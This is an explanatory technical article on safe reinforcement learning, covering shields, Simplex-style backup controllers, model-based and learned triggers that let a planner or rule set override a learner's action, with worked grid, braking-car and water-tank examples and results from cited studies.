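# Planners and rules that take over from a learned policy in safety-critical states

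## Background: a learner, a planner and a rule for who acts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by letting it try things and scoring the results. Nobody has to write down what the program should do in each situation, which makes the method attractive for robots, vehicles and games. But the program makes mistakes during training and sometimes long after it, and in a car or a chemical plant some mistakes are too harmful to accept. One response is to let a *learner*, usually a neural network, choose the actions and have another component step in when the next action could lead to harm. That component may be a *planner*, which searches a model of the world for a better action, or a *rule set*, a list of fixed conditions that permit, forbid or require particular actions. A test called the *trigger* determines when it takes over from the learner.

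### How a learner learns

At each time step the learner finds itself in a *state*, picks an *action*, lands in a new state and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the mapping from states to actions, and training consists of changing that mapping. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. A robot on a very small grid will do as an example:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
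| **Top row** | | | | | |
| **Bottom row** | start | | pit | | goal |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move against the edge leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Falling into the pit gives a reward of -1, and the robot then stays there until the episode ends at 20 steps. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

The learner's aim is a high *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

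Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a shorter route scores slightly better than a longer one.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the *Q-value* of an action in a state as the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. If the robot is in the cell just left of the pit and behaves perfectly after its next move, going up leads to the goal on the fifth move, for a Q-value of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Going left wastes two moves and gives about 0.94. Going right gives −1. A learner that had these Q-values would only need to pick the action with the largest one.

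It starts without them, because it has no access to the probabilities and rewards that govern the world. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps a table with an entry for each state and action and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot tries "right" beside the pit and falls in, and the entry for that move drops to −0.5. Until the robot fell in, the table contained no information about the pit.

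The robot still falls into the pit after its table is right, because training normally mixes in random moves. Without them, the learner would always take the action that looks best and might never discover a better one. If one move in ten is random, a robot standing beside the pit steps into it on one visit in forty.

A larger penalty for falling does not remove the problem, since the learner still has to incur the penalty before it can learn to avoid it. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) report that when safety is expressed through the reward, the learner usually behaves unsafely, especially early in training, and later becomes safer but without any guarantee of safety. They also cite evidence that trained policies struggle in situations unlike those they were trained on.

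### What planners and rule sets do well and badly

A symbolic planner works on statements about the world, such as "cabinet 1 is closed" or "the robot is next to cabinet 1". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which change the statements. For example, the action "open" requires the robot to be near a closed object that can be opened, and its effect is that the object is no longer closed. Given a goal, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. On the grid, it would find a path around the pit without ever falling in, because its model already includes the pit.

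A planner's success then depends on its model of the world. Gordon, Fox and Farhadi (2019), in *What Should I Do Now?*, tested a planner in simulated kitchens on tasks such as putting a bowl in the microwave. On its own, the planner completed 11% of the tasks in rooms new to the system. It treated what the robot had seen so far as the whole world, so it classed a task as impossible whenever the robot had not yet seen a place where the object could be. In a separate run with perfect object recognition, it completed 43%. The purely learned version did worse than the planner. It never learned a working policy, even with extra rewards for intermediate steps, because it had to complete a long correct sequence by chance before it could improve.

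A rule set is simpler than a planner and usually faster, because it doesn't have to search while the agent is running. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) wrote two rules for Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface when it has plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. People can read and debate such rules, but the rules don't specify how to play well, and they cover only the dangers their writers thought of. For cars, Alshiekh and colleagues propose putting red lights and speed limits into the rules and leaving smooth driving and the passenger's preferences to learning.

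### Unsafe states and safety-critical states

An *unsafe state* is one that breaks a stated safety condition. The pit is the only unsafe state on the grid. A *safety-critical state* is safe, but at least one available action leads to an unsafe state or makes one unavoidable. The grid's three safety-critical states are the cells to the left and right of the pit and the cell above it.

The cell above the pit lies on every route to the goal, so a robot barred from all safety-critical cells would stay safe but never get there. A trigger therefore usually tests the proposed action together with the state, and lets the robot cross the dangerous cell as long as it keeps moving sideways.

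If the cell left of the pit is icy, a robot that enters it from the start slides into the pit whatever it does next. The start cell is then safety-critical, even though it does not touch the pit. A trigger that looks only one move ahead would let the robot onto the ice and activate only when no action could help. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

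In the water tank example, the tank must stay below 100 litres, water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore raise the level by 6 litres before anyone can close it again, if no water flows out. The safety component therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

### One pass through the control loop

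With these parts in place, a single time step runs as follows.

1. The learner reads the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The trigger tests the pair. Krasowski and colleagues write the test as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 for an action it has verified as safe and 0 for any other.
3. If φ(s, a) = 1, the action goes ahead. If not, the planner or rule set supplies a safe replacement, ψ(s).
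4. The world moves to a new state and returns a reward.
5. The training algorithm updates the learner.

Beside the pit, the learner proposes "right", the test returns 0, the planner substitutes "up", and the robot moves to the top row. The training algorithm can then credit the outcome either to "up", which the robot did, or to "right", which the learner proposed. It can also add a penalty for needing the planner's help.

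Krasowski and colleagues allow the test in step 2 to reject a harmless action, but never to pass a harmful one. Meeting this requirement takes a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the real system, and their guarantees are unavailable without one.

Step 3 describes an *override*, which replaces the learner's action before the agent carries it out. Some designs instead remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses. Others give *advice*, which the learner may ignore. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes forced intervention, for example when estimated risk passes a threshold, from systems in which the learner asks for help. It argues, among other objections, that human supervisors who force corrections cannot fully observe what the agent is about to do and may interrupt a manoeuvre that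 would have recovered the situation.

The safety of an intervention depends on the component that makes it. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid with holes. A failed constraint check is one of the events that trigger the planner, a small language model. The planner's instructions list the unsafe actions and forbid them, but it can still pick one.

### Planners that work for other reasons

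Many systems combine a planner with a learner for reasons unrelated to safety. In some, the planner always directs the learner. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes a planner that gives the learner subgoals one at a time. It replans at fixed intervals, and also when the learner does not complete a subgoal within its allotted steps. Neither condition depends on danger, so walking towards a pit would not by itself trigger a new plan.

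Some other systems call the planner occasionally, but to save effort. In HIP-RL, a kitchen system by Gordon and colleagues, a learned "meta-controller" repeatedly chooses whether to explore, look around, go somewhere, call the planner or stop. Its training rewards finished tasks and penalizes time taken, so it calls the planner when planning is likely to be worth the time.

The combination did much better than its parts. HIP-RL completed 46% of the kitchen tasks in unfamiliar rooms, against the planner's 11%. On a set of questions that a robot answers by searching a kitchen ("Is there a mug in the microwave?"), it was right 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the planner alone and 53% for the best earlier system. It also needed fewer steps per question than that earlier system (358 against 587) and fewer high-level decisions in training (about 120,000 against 500,000). These figures are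 good evidence that planning and learning make up for each other's weaknesses. They don't measure safety, because the only thing that could go wrong in those kitchens was failing the task.

### Origins: Simplex and the first shields

The idea of placing a trusted component behind an untrusted one comes from control engineering. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories and armed forces update their software without fear. They describe a line manager who refused an improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

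The Simplex architecture lets new and possibly faulty control software run a machine under the protection of a trusted safety unit. The new software can interact with the outside world only through that unit, so the unit can keep the system safe. In modern terms, the unit's trusted controller is a *backup policy*, a simple controller relied on to keep the system safe when it starts from certain states. *Run-time assurance* is the broader engineering practice of monitoring a controller and changing its unsafe commands while it runs.

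Sha and colleagues demonstrated the architecture on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. By their account, the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. Crenshaw's (2008) dissertation on Simplex describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The untrusted algorithm doesn't have to be written by a person, and a neural network suits this role well because it is at least as hard to verify as a stranger's code.

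Alshiekh and colleagues brought the arrangement to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper. They adapted the *shield*, a component that researchers in formal verification had devised a few years earlier to correct the outputs of other kinds of system. A shield, computed from a written safety condition and a rough model of the world, blocks or replaces unsafe actions. They required that the agent never break the condition, during or after training, and that the shield interfere only when necessary.

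They tested it on two grid worlds, a simulated car, Seaquest and the water tank. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of both rules and left the score unchanged. However, the test conditions were favorable. The shield for the grid worlds came from an exact model, and the one for Seaquest received oxygen and depth directly from the simulator, while the learner had only the screen image.

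### What the experiments count

Suppose the robot runs ten episodes on the original grid, without ice. In eight it takes a shortest route of six moves. In one it steps right twice and falls into the pit, and in another it stays at the start until time runs out. Suppose it then repeats the ten episodes with a planner that overrides the fatal move and a learner that otherwise behaves as before.

| Measure | Definition | Learner alone | With override |
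|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | Time steps that enter or stay in an unsafe state | 19 | 0 |
| Violations | Entries into an unsafe state, however long the stay | 1 | 0 |
| Intervention rate | How often the planner or rule set steps in | – | 1 in 74 steps, or 0.1 per episode |
| Goal-reaching rate | Share of episodes that complete the task | 80% | 90% |
| Return | Discounted reward from the start, averaged over episodes | 0.66 | 0.86 |
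| Time to goal | Steps taken in the episodes that reach the goal | 6 | 6 |

One fall can count as 19 unsafe steps or as one violation, depending on the measure, so counts of unsafe steps and counts of violations can't be compared directly. A robot that never leaves the start takes no unsafe steps, so a count of unsafe steps should be reported with how often the robot reaches its goal.

The same caution applies, less strongly, to time to goal. *HyPlan* (2025), a driving system that combines a planner with a learned component, was among the safer systems in its tests but took the longest to arrive. A purely learned driver reached the goal fastest but was less safe.

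## Finding safety-critical states by looking ahead in a model

One kind of trigger simulates the learner's proposed action in a model of the world. It allows the action only if the agent could still avoid every unsafe state afterwards.

A car is approaching a stationary lorry at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and runs the trigger every 0.5 seconds. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so if the car brakes at once, it needs 10 m. If it holds its speed until the next check, it covers 5 m first and needs 15 m in all. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check, it covers 5.25 m, reaches 11 m/s, and then needs 12.1 m to stop, for a total of 17.35 m.

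At a gap of 16 m, the trigger allows "hold speed" but blocks "accelerate", so its output depends on the action as well as the state. Half a second later, the gap is 11 m and holding speed fails the test, so the car brakes and stops with 1 m to spare.

The car is an easy case because a formula gives its stopping distance. Without such a formula, a designer can compute in advance whether each state is safety-critical, or run a simulation from the current state at each step.

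### Computing a shield in advance

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-step calculation as a game in which the environment plays against the agent.

1. **Write the safety condition.** Alshiekh and colleagues use temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "until". A condition that spans several steps needs a memory, which becomes part of the state. For the water tank, the state would include how long the valve has been open.
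2. **Build an abstract model.** It keeps only what matters for safety. In the game Pac-Man, the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts matter, but the dots left to collect do not. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, left the dots out and reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².
3. **Let the environment choose the outcome.** The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks the worst result that the model allows.
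4. **Work backwards from the unsafe states.** Each pass adds the states in which the environment can answer every action by moving the agent into a state already on the list. The passes stop when one adds nothing new.
5. **Read off the shield.** The states not on the list form the *winning region*. In each of them, the shield allows the actions that keep the agent in the region whatever the environment does.

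On the small grid with ice to the left of the pit, the list starts with the pit. The first pass adds the icy cell, because no move there is sure to keep the robot out of the pit. The second pass adds nothing, because every other cell has a move that avoids both. The shield therefore blocks "right" in the start cell, "down" in the cells above the ice and the pit, and "left" in the cell to the right of the pit. With a longer stretch of ice, each pass would add another cell, and the shield would stop the robot from stepping onto the ice.

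Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, within the model, these classical shields keep the agent safe and do not interfere with an agent that is already safe. Their weakness is in step 3, where a one-in-a-million gust of wind counts as much as a daily one.

### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before the learner chooses, by offering it only the safe actions, or after, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. On the grid without ice, a pre-shield offers a robot beside the pit only "up", "down" and "left".

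Heck and colleagues show how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield can allow the actions that a post-shield would leave unchanged, and a post-shield can replace any action that is not on a pre-shield's list. The two differ more in practice. A pre-shield must test every action, so the car would need three calculations at each check. A post-shield needs one, plus a search for a replacement if the chosen action fails the test. A pre-shield also needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that versions of several common algorithms can. A post-shield is easier to attach, but when it replaces an action, the learner receives a reward for an action it did not choose, which complicates training.

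### Simulating the backup policy

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, does without the table of states. The method runs a short simulation at every step:

1. Predict the state that the learner's action leads to.
2. From that state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation arrives, without passing through an unsafe state, somewhere the backup policy can stay safe indefinitely, carry out the learner's action.
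4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action instead.

A state that passes this test is a *recoverable state*. For the car, the backup policy is full braking. If the car holds its speed when the gap is 16 m, the simulation starts from a gap of 11 m. Braking then reduces the gap to 6.6, 3.5, 1.6 and 1 m over successive half-seconds, and the car stops, so the action passes. If the car accelerates instead, the simulation starts from a gap of 10.75 m and a speed of 11 m/s. The gap shrinks to 5.9 m and then 2.25 m, and the car hits the lorry during the third half-second of braking.

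The safety proof starts with an agent in a recoverable state. If the learner's action passes the test, the next state is also recoverable. If the action fails, the backup policy acts instead, continuing along a path that ends in safety. The agent therefore never leaves the recoverable states. The proof assumes that the model predicts each next state exactly and that the sensors locate obstacles correctly.

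N must be large enough for the backup policy to finish. The car needs four half-second steps to brake, so a simulation that stopped after three would reject a harmless action. That mistake causes an unnecessary intervention but no crash. For the same reason, the test can safely return "not recoverable" if the computer runs out of time.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. The learner trained on runs of 200 steps, and in runs of that length it kept the pole within the safe angle without the shield, which only reduced the distance the cart covered. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learner alone spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded version was safe throughout. The pole's dynamics required an approximation that the formal guarantee does not cover, so only the experiment supports the shielded cart's safety.

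### Precision and computing cost

A safe set computed in advance can account for every possible escape, whereas the simulation tests only one. Suppose the car is 9 m from the lorry at 10 m/s and the lane beside the lorry is empty. Full braking would not prevent a collision, so the recoverability test classifies the state as unrecoverable even if the car could still swerve. A game that included steering would classify it as safe. How often a simulation-based trigger intervenes therefore depends on how good its backup policy is.

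Tables are less precise about speed and distance, because the game needs a finite number of states and its designer has to divide both into bands. If one band covers 10 to 15 m/s, the table has to treat every car in it as moving at 15 m/s. A car at 10 m/s then needs a gap of 30 m to hold its speed, twice what it would otherwise need. The simulation avoids this by using the measured speed.

Narrower bands mean more states. The backward calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, but that size can grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. For a car that must handle unfamiliar streets, those quantities include the positions of walls and trees. Bastani avoids this growth by checking only the current state on the current street, which requires up to N simulated steps per decision.

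Computing a table in advance can take hours. Jansen and colleagues split the calculation into many small ones and looked only ten steps ahead, but their largest Pac-Man maze, with four ghosts, still took about 269,000 separate calculations and five and a half hours on a single processor core. During play, the shield only has to look up the result.

### Shields that accept some risk

Sometimes every action carries some risk, and a classical shield then has nothing to offer. Jansen and colleagues compare the available actions with one another instead. For each action α, they compute val(α), the probability of later reaching an unsafe state if the agent behaves as safely as possible after α. The lowest of these values in a state is optval. The shield allows α if

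δ · val(α) ≤ optval

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk:

| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk allowed at δ = 0.5 | Another action allowed | Another action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | none with any risk | 0.1% |

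The test always leaves at least one action available, whereas a fixed limit of 5% would leave none in the second row. The last row shows a drawback of relative limits. If one action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that has some risk, however small.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield during 300 episodes of training. In a small maze with one ghost, Pac-Man won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. The figures were 40% and 4% with two ghosts, and 7% and 1% with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, Pac-Man won no games with or without the shield. The shield still raised the average score, but ten steps of lookahead were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

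These shields don't limit the total risk. val(α) is calculated as if the agent acts as safely as possible after α, but the shield may allow another risky action at the next step. Suppose a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 5%, and a robot keeps taking a shortcut with a 5% risk of an accident. After 20 shortcuts, the chance of at least one accident is 64%.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully repair this. In an example like the one they use, a fair coin sends a robot into a left or a right room. Each room has a lever that destroys the robot and a harmless door, and the accepted risk of destruction is 50%. A robot that pulls the lever in only one of the two rooms stays within that limit. A shield that allows both levers also allows a robot to pull whichever one it finds, which is certain to destroy it. A shield that blocks either lever interferes with a robot that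 pulls only that one and was within the limit. So a shield for probabilistic safety must either give up its guarantee or sometimes override an acceptable policy.

They propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything that could have happened on other paths. It keeps the guarantee, but in their tests it allowed only the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best, keeps a running total of the risk taken, and permits only the safest actions once the total reaches the limit. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. The most promising design starts strict and permits more actions as it processes records of what agents have done. It stays within the risk limit throughout and became much more permissive than the other safe shields, but it can need many records.

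### Sorting states by risk

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of risk calculation to sort states into four groups. They call an action safe if its risk is at most a chosen threshold ε. With ε = 0 and a choice between braking, holding speed and accelerating, the car at 10 m/s fits their scheme as follows:

| Group | Definition | Gap to the lorry |
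|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is safe | 17.35 m or more |
| Critical | Some actions are safe and some are not | 10 m to 17.35 m |
| Dangerous | No action is safe, but nothing has gone wrong yet | Less than 10 m |
| Unsafe | The agent has broken the safety condition | 0 m |

The shield restricts actions only in the middle two groups. In critical states, it blocks actions whose risk exceeds the threshold. In dangerous states, it allows only the least risky action, although designers can choose another fallback, such as an emergency stop.

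Rieder and colleagues then turn the shield's table into decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions such as whether the nearest car is closer than 10 m. For a simulated three-lane highway, the table had 232,216 entries. A tree with 57 nodes sorted all the states into the four groups without error, and further trees, with 45 nodes on average, listed the allowed actions within a group. The size of the trees suggests that a person could read these rules, which are derived from a model instead of written by hand, but Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand them.

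### Checking only where it matters

Checking every step wastes effort if most states are safe. Jansen and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse where forklifts can collide at crossings, especially near the exit. Without a shield, the learner finished 16% of its training episodes successfully. The success rate rose to 31% when the two crossings nearest the exit were shielded, 59% with four crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more states made very little difference.

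In the warehouse, the researchers chose the places to check, whereas *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) finds them by analysing the trained neural network. The method divides the network's possible inputs into regions and uses sampling to guess which regions the network always acts safely in. A formal verification program then tries to prove each guess. The shield runs only in the regions without a proof. The method merges these regions into larger blocks so that they are quick to look up. The blocks may include some safe inputs but never leave out an unsafe one.

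Their experiments show why both the proof and the shield are useful. In Particle World, a simple navigation task, five trained networks had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verification program found inputs that would make each of them collide. A shield that checked every step prevented all collisions. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but an episode needed 31 to 40 times as much computing as without a shield. When the shield was restricted to the unproven regions, it was active 29% to 45% of the time, and an episode needed 13 to 22 times as much computing as without a shield.

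In a second task, where a robot navigated without a map, the full shield multiplied the computation by about 4.5 and the restricted one by 1.5 to 3.6. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs in that task to save time, so its safe regions were identified by sampling alone. In Particle World, the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network. Each proof applies only to the network it was made for, so further training would invalidate it. The method therefore suits a finished policy better than one that is still learning.

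### Early and late triggers

Most shields step in only when the learner is about to take an unsafe action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can leave an agent stuck or going back and forth at the edge of the safe region. Their shield steps in if the learner's policy would lead to an unsafe action within the next N steps.

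The shield works with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of the world and trains in it. When the trigger activates, the shield copies the Q-values of the nearby states and updates the copy by simulating moves, with unsafe moves already replaced. The agent then acts on the updated copy. Every move still goes through a last-moment safety test, so N affects where the agent goes but not whether it stays safe.

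Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then put new obstacles across its usual route. Without a shield, the agent collided with them. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it halted in front of the obstacles and never reached the goal. With local replanning at N = 0, it went round in a loop. At N = 1 it reached the goal by routes averaging 6% longer than the shortest possible, and at N = 2 by routes averaging 5% longer. Computing time per step rose from 1.15 seconds at N = 1 to 1.76 seconds at N = 2.

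Looking further ahead did not always help. In another grid, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step. The shield that stopped the agent did best, because waiting at the gate was the fastest plan. The predictive shields led to routes that were 5% to 7% longer. A detour would have been better if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later.

The car example involves a similar trade-off. With a late trigger, the car can hold its speed at 16 m but then has to brake almost as hard as it can. Braking from 16 m would take only 3.1 m/s² and would leave a margin if the road were wetter than in the model. But a trigger set that early would override a learner that was about to brake on its own at the next step.

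Könighofer and colleagues measured a related drawback of strict shields with a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. A shield that accepted no risk sent the drone the long way round a building. Shields with risk limits of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or none, but it committed more violations than with the strict shield.

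The danger of a late trigger depends on how the trigger handles what lies beyond its horizon. Bastani's test rejects an action if the backup policy has not reached safety by the last simulated step, so a short horizon makes the test more cautious. A short horizon has the opposite effect on the ten-step shield for Pac-Man, which doesn't check anything after the tenth step. In the four-ghost maze, the shield could allow every move along a path that ended with Pac-Man surrounded.

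Jansen and colleagues also suggest adjusting the shield while it runs. If the agent stops making progress, they lower δ so that more actions become available, and restore it once the agent moves on. This can free a stuck agent without a new calculation, but it allows more risk when the safer actions aren't producing progress.

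## Finding safety-critical states from learned risk and uncertainty

A shield or a simulated backup policy needs a model that predicts what each action will do. Nobody has an accurate enough model for a robot arm pulling one block out of a pile, so designers instead use experience to train the estimate that triggers the takeover. A trained estimate can miss dangerous states as well as flag safe ones, while a sound model-based test makes only the second mistake.

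| What the trigger estimates | Input | Threshold | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of future harm | State and proposed action | A fixed limit on the estimated risk | Rates a harmful action as safe where data are thin |
| The learner's uncertainty | Disagreement or spread in its predictions | A level that is high by recent standards | Misses confident mistakes and reacts to harmless novelty |
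| Whether stepping in pays | State, proposals or recent progress | A price per intervention | Accepts harm if the price is too high |

### Estimating the chance of future harm

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to break a safety condition after a proposed action. It learns much as Q-learning does, with harm in the place of reward:

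Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and E averages over what may happen next. If the estimate exceeds a limit ε, a second policy trained to lower the risk replaces the learner's action with its own.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a certain crash seven steps away scores 0.48, about the same as an even chance of a crash at the next step (0.45). With a limit ε of 0.3, the trigger would respond to a certain crash up to 11 steps ahead. The designer therefore sets the warning distance by choosing γ and ε together.

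The critic cannot learn about harm without examples of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these before training by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle, or by adding random noise to a robot arm's movements when the arm was close enough to topple some blocks. They recorded 20,000 steps for one block task, though 1,000 were enough. The method performed much worse without this preparation, while turning off later updates to the critic and the second policy reduced performance less.

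*Recovery RL* scores each method by its number of successes per violation. Its method scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a real surgical robot avoiding obstacles. The earlier methods usually completed a similar number of tasks but with many more violations. In most tasks, the second policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The trigger had detected the danger, but either it had switched policies too late or the second policy couldn't avoid the violation.

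*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a system that learns from a fixed set of recordings. Its critics classify some unsafe actions as safe. They are less accurate when the recordings include few states near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which can lead to safety violations or too much caution.

A critic can also rank actions correctly and still fail to trigger a takeover. Suppose it gives every dangerous action a risk of 0.2 and every safe one 0.1. A limit of 0.3 would never stop a dangerous action. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) measured this problem in a collision predictor for robots. Without a training term that matched predicted risks to observed frequencies, the predictor ranked cases almost as well, but its average calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.14.

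### Judging a whole manoeuvre

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned risk estimate with written rules. The rules define whether the next step is safe. For example, the agent must not enter a cell with a pedestrian in it. But the learner chooses *options*, behaviours that last several steps, such as "go up to the next intersection", so a neural safety critic estimates the probability that every step of an option will be safe. If an option takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being safe, that probability is about 60%.

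The critic does not need a model of the city. After each step, it multiplies the value the rules assign to that step by its estimate for the rest of the option, then moves its earlier estimate towards this product.

Instead of applying a hard threshold, this design multiplies the learner's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the learner would go up 80% of the time and left 20%, and the critic's safety estimates for these options are 10% and 90%, the chance of going up falls to 31%. A dangerous option becomes less likely but remains possible. If both options were estimated to be only 1% safe, the learner's probabilities wouldn't change.

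Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two maps of a simulated city. On the larger one, pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours and a military zone is always off limits. The agent committed almost no violations when its critic was trained beforehand. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than the same learner without protection, and 83% fewer than one trained with an adjustable penalty for violations. A learner with a shield that checked single steps also committed few violations, but it never solved the task. A single-step learner without a shield didn't solve it either, so the shield was probably not the cause.

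The smaller map allows a cleaner comparison because every method solved it. On that map, the agent had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move at each step, so turning away from pedestrians at the last moment could fail. Compared with the single-step shield, option shielding reduced violations by 98% with a pretrained critic and by 75% with one that learned during the task. The 75% figure is fairer for an agent that starts from nothing, since pretraining requires separate data collection. Both results depend on correct rules, noise-free sensors and ready-made options.

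### Stepping in when the learner is unsure

A risk estimate is least reliable in states unlike those in its training data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore trains a critic that outputs both a risk and a measure of how much evidence supports it. A recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or the evidence too weak. The thresholds come from recorded data that the critic did not train on.

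In two simulated handling tasks and the real task of plugging in a USB connector, the system had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than methods that use a recovery policy without this uncertainty test. It offers no formal guarantee, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* uses uncertainty alone, without a risk estimate. Its learner controls a simulated car's speed at intersections without traffic lights. When the learner is unsure, it follows a rule-based expert that has full information about the surrounding traffic and is available only during training.

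The trigger measures two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of experience and shrinks with more data. The learner has several output branches trained on different samples of its experience, and the trigger measures how much their predictions of the worst outcomes differ. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance or hidden facts, such as a car behind a building, and more training does not remove it. The trigger measures it as the spread of the bad outcomes predicted for the chosen action.

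Advice starts when either measure exceeds a set percentile of its own recent values. A fixed threshold would be hard to choose because the measures' typical values change during training. But a percentile doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. If the threshold were the 90th percentile and uncertainty had no overall trend, each measure would exceed it on about one step in ten, whether traffic was heavy or the road was empty.

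Once advice starts, the learner follows the expert for a *commitment* period and then drives without help for a *cooldown* period. This exposes it to whole manoeuvres instead of isolated corrections. A budget also limits the share of training steps in which it can receive advice. The success rates below are for trained drivers at unfamiliar intersections:

| Training and testing | Success at 75% traffic density | Success at full density |
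|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step of advice, one of cooldown, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps of each, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps of each, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| Best advice settings, plus braking when uncertain during the test | 76.1% | 67.2% |

The reported gain of 5–7% is thus in percentage points, and it is about as large as the variation between runs. Each setting had only three training runs. The timing mattered at least as much as the trigger, since single steps of advice did not clearly help and too much advice did harm. An optional rule ended the commitment early once the learner's action looked better than the expert's. With the 75% budget, this rule raised success at the lower density from 64.2% to 72.1%, but it did not help with the 50% budget.

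These tests don't show how many crashes the advice prevented during training. The last row is closer to a safety test because the car braked to a stop whenever aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. It still failed in 24% and 33% of trials, counting collisions, leaving the road and running out of time as failures.

### Does uncertain mean dangerous?

A robot that has fallen into the pit a hundred times from the cell to the pit's left is certain what "right" does there. If it randomly chose "right" during training, a test of uncertainty alone would allow the move, but a risk estimate would block it.

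Confident mistakes are harder to catch. If a car has only driven on dry roads, its network's output branches may all agree that it can stop within 10 m, and they will still agree when a wet road looks dry. Disagreement reveals a gap in experience only if the network can distinguish the new situation from familiar ones and the branches respond to it differently.

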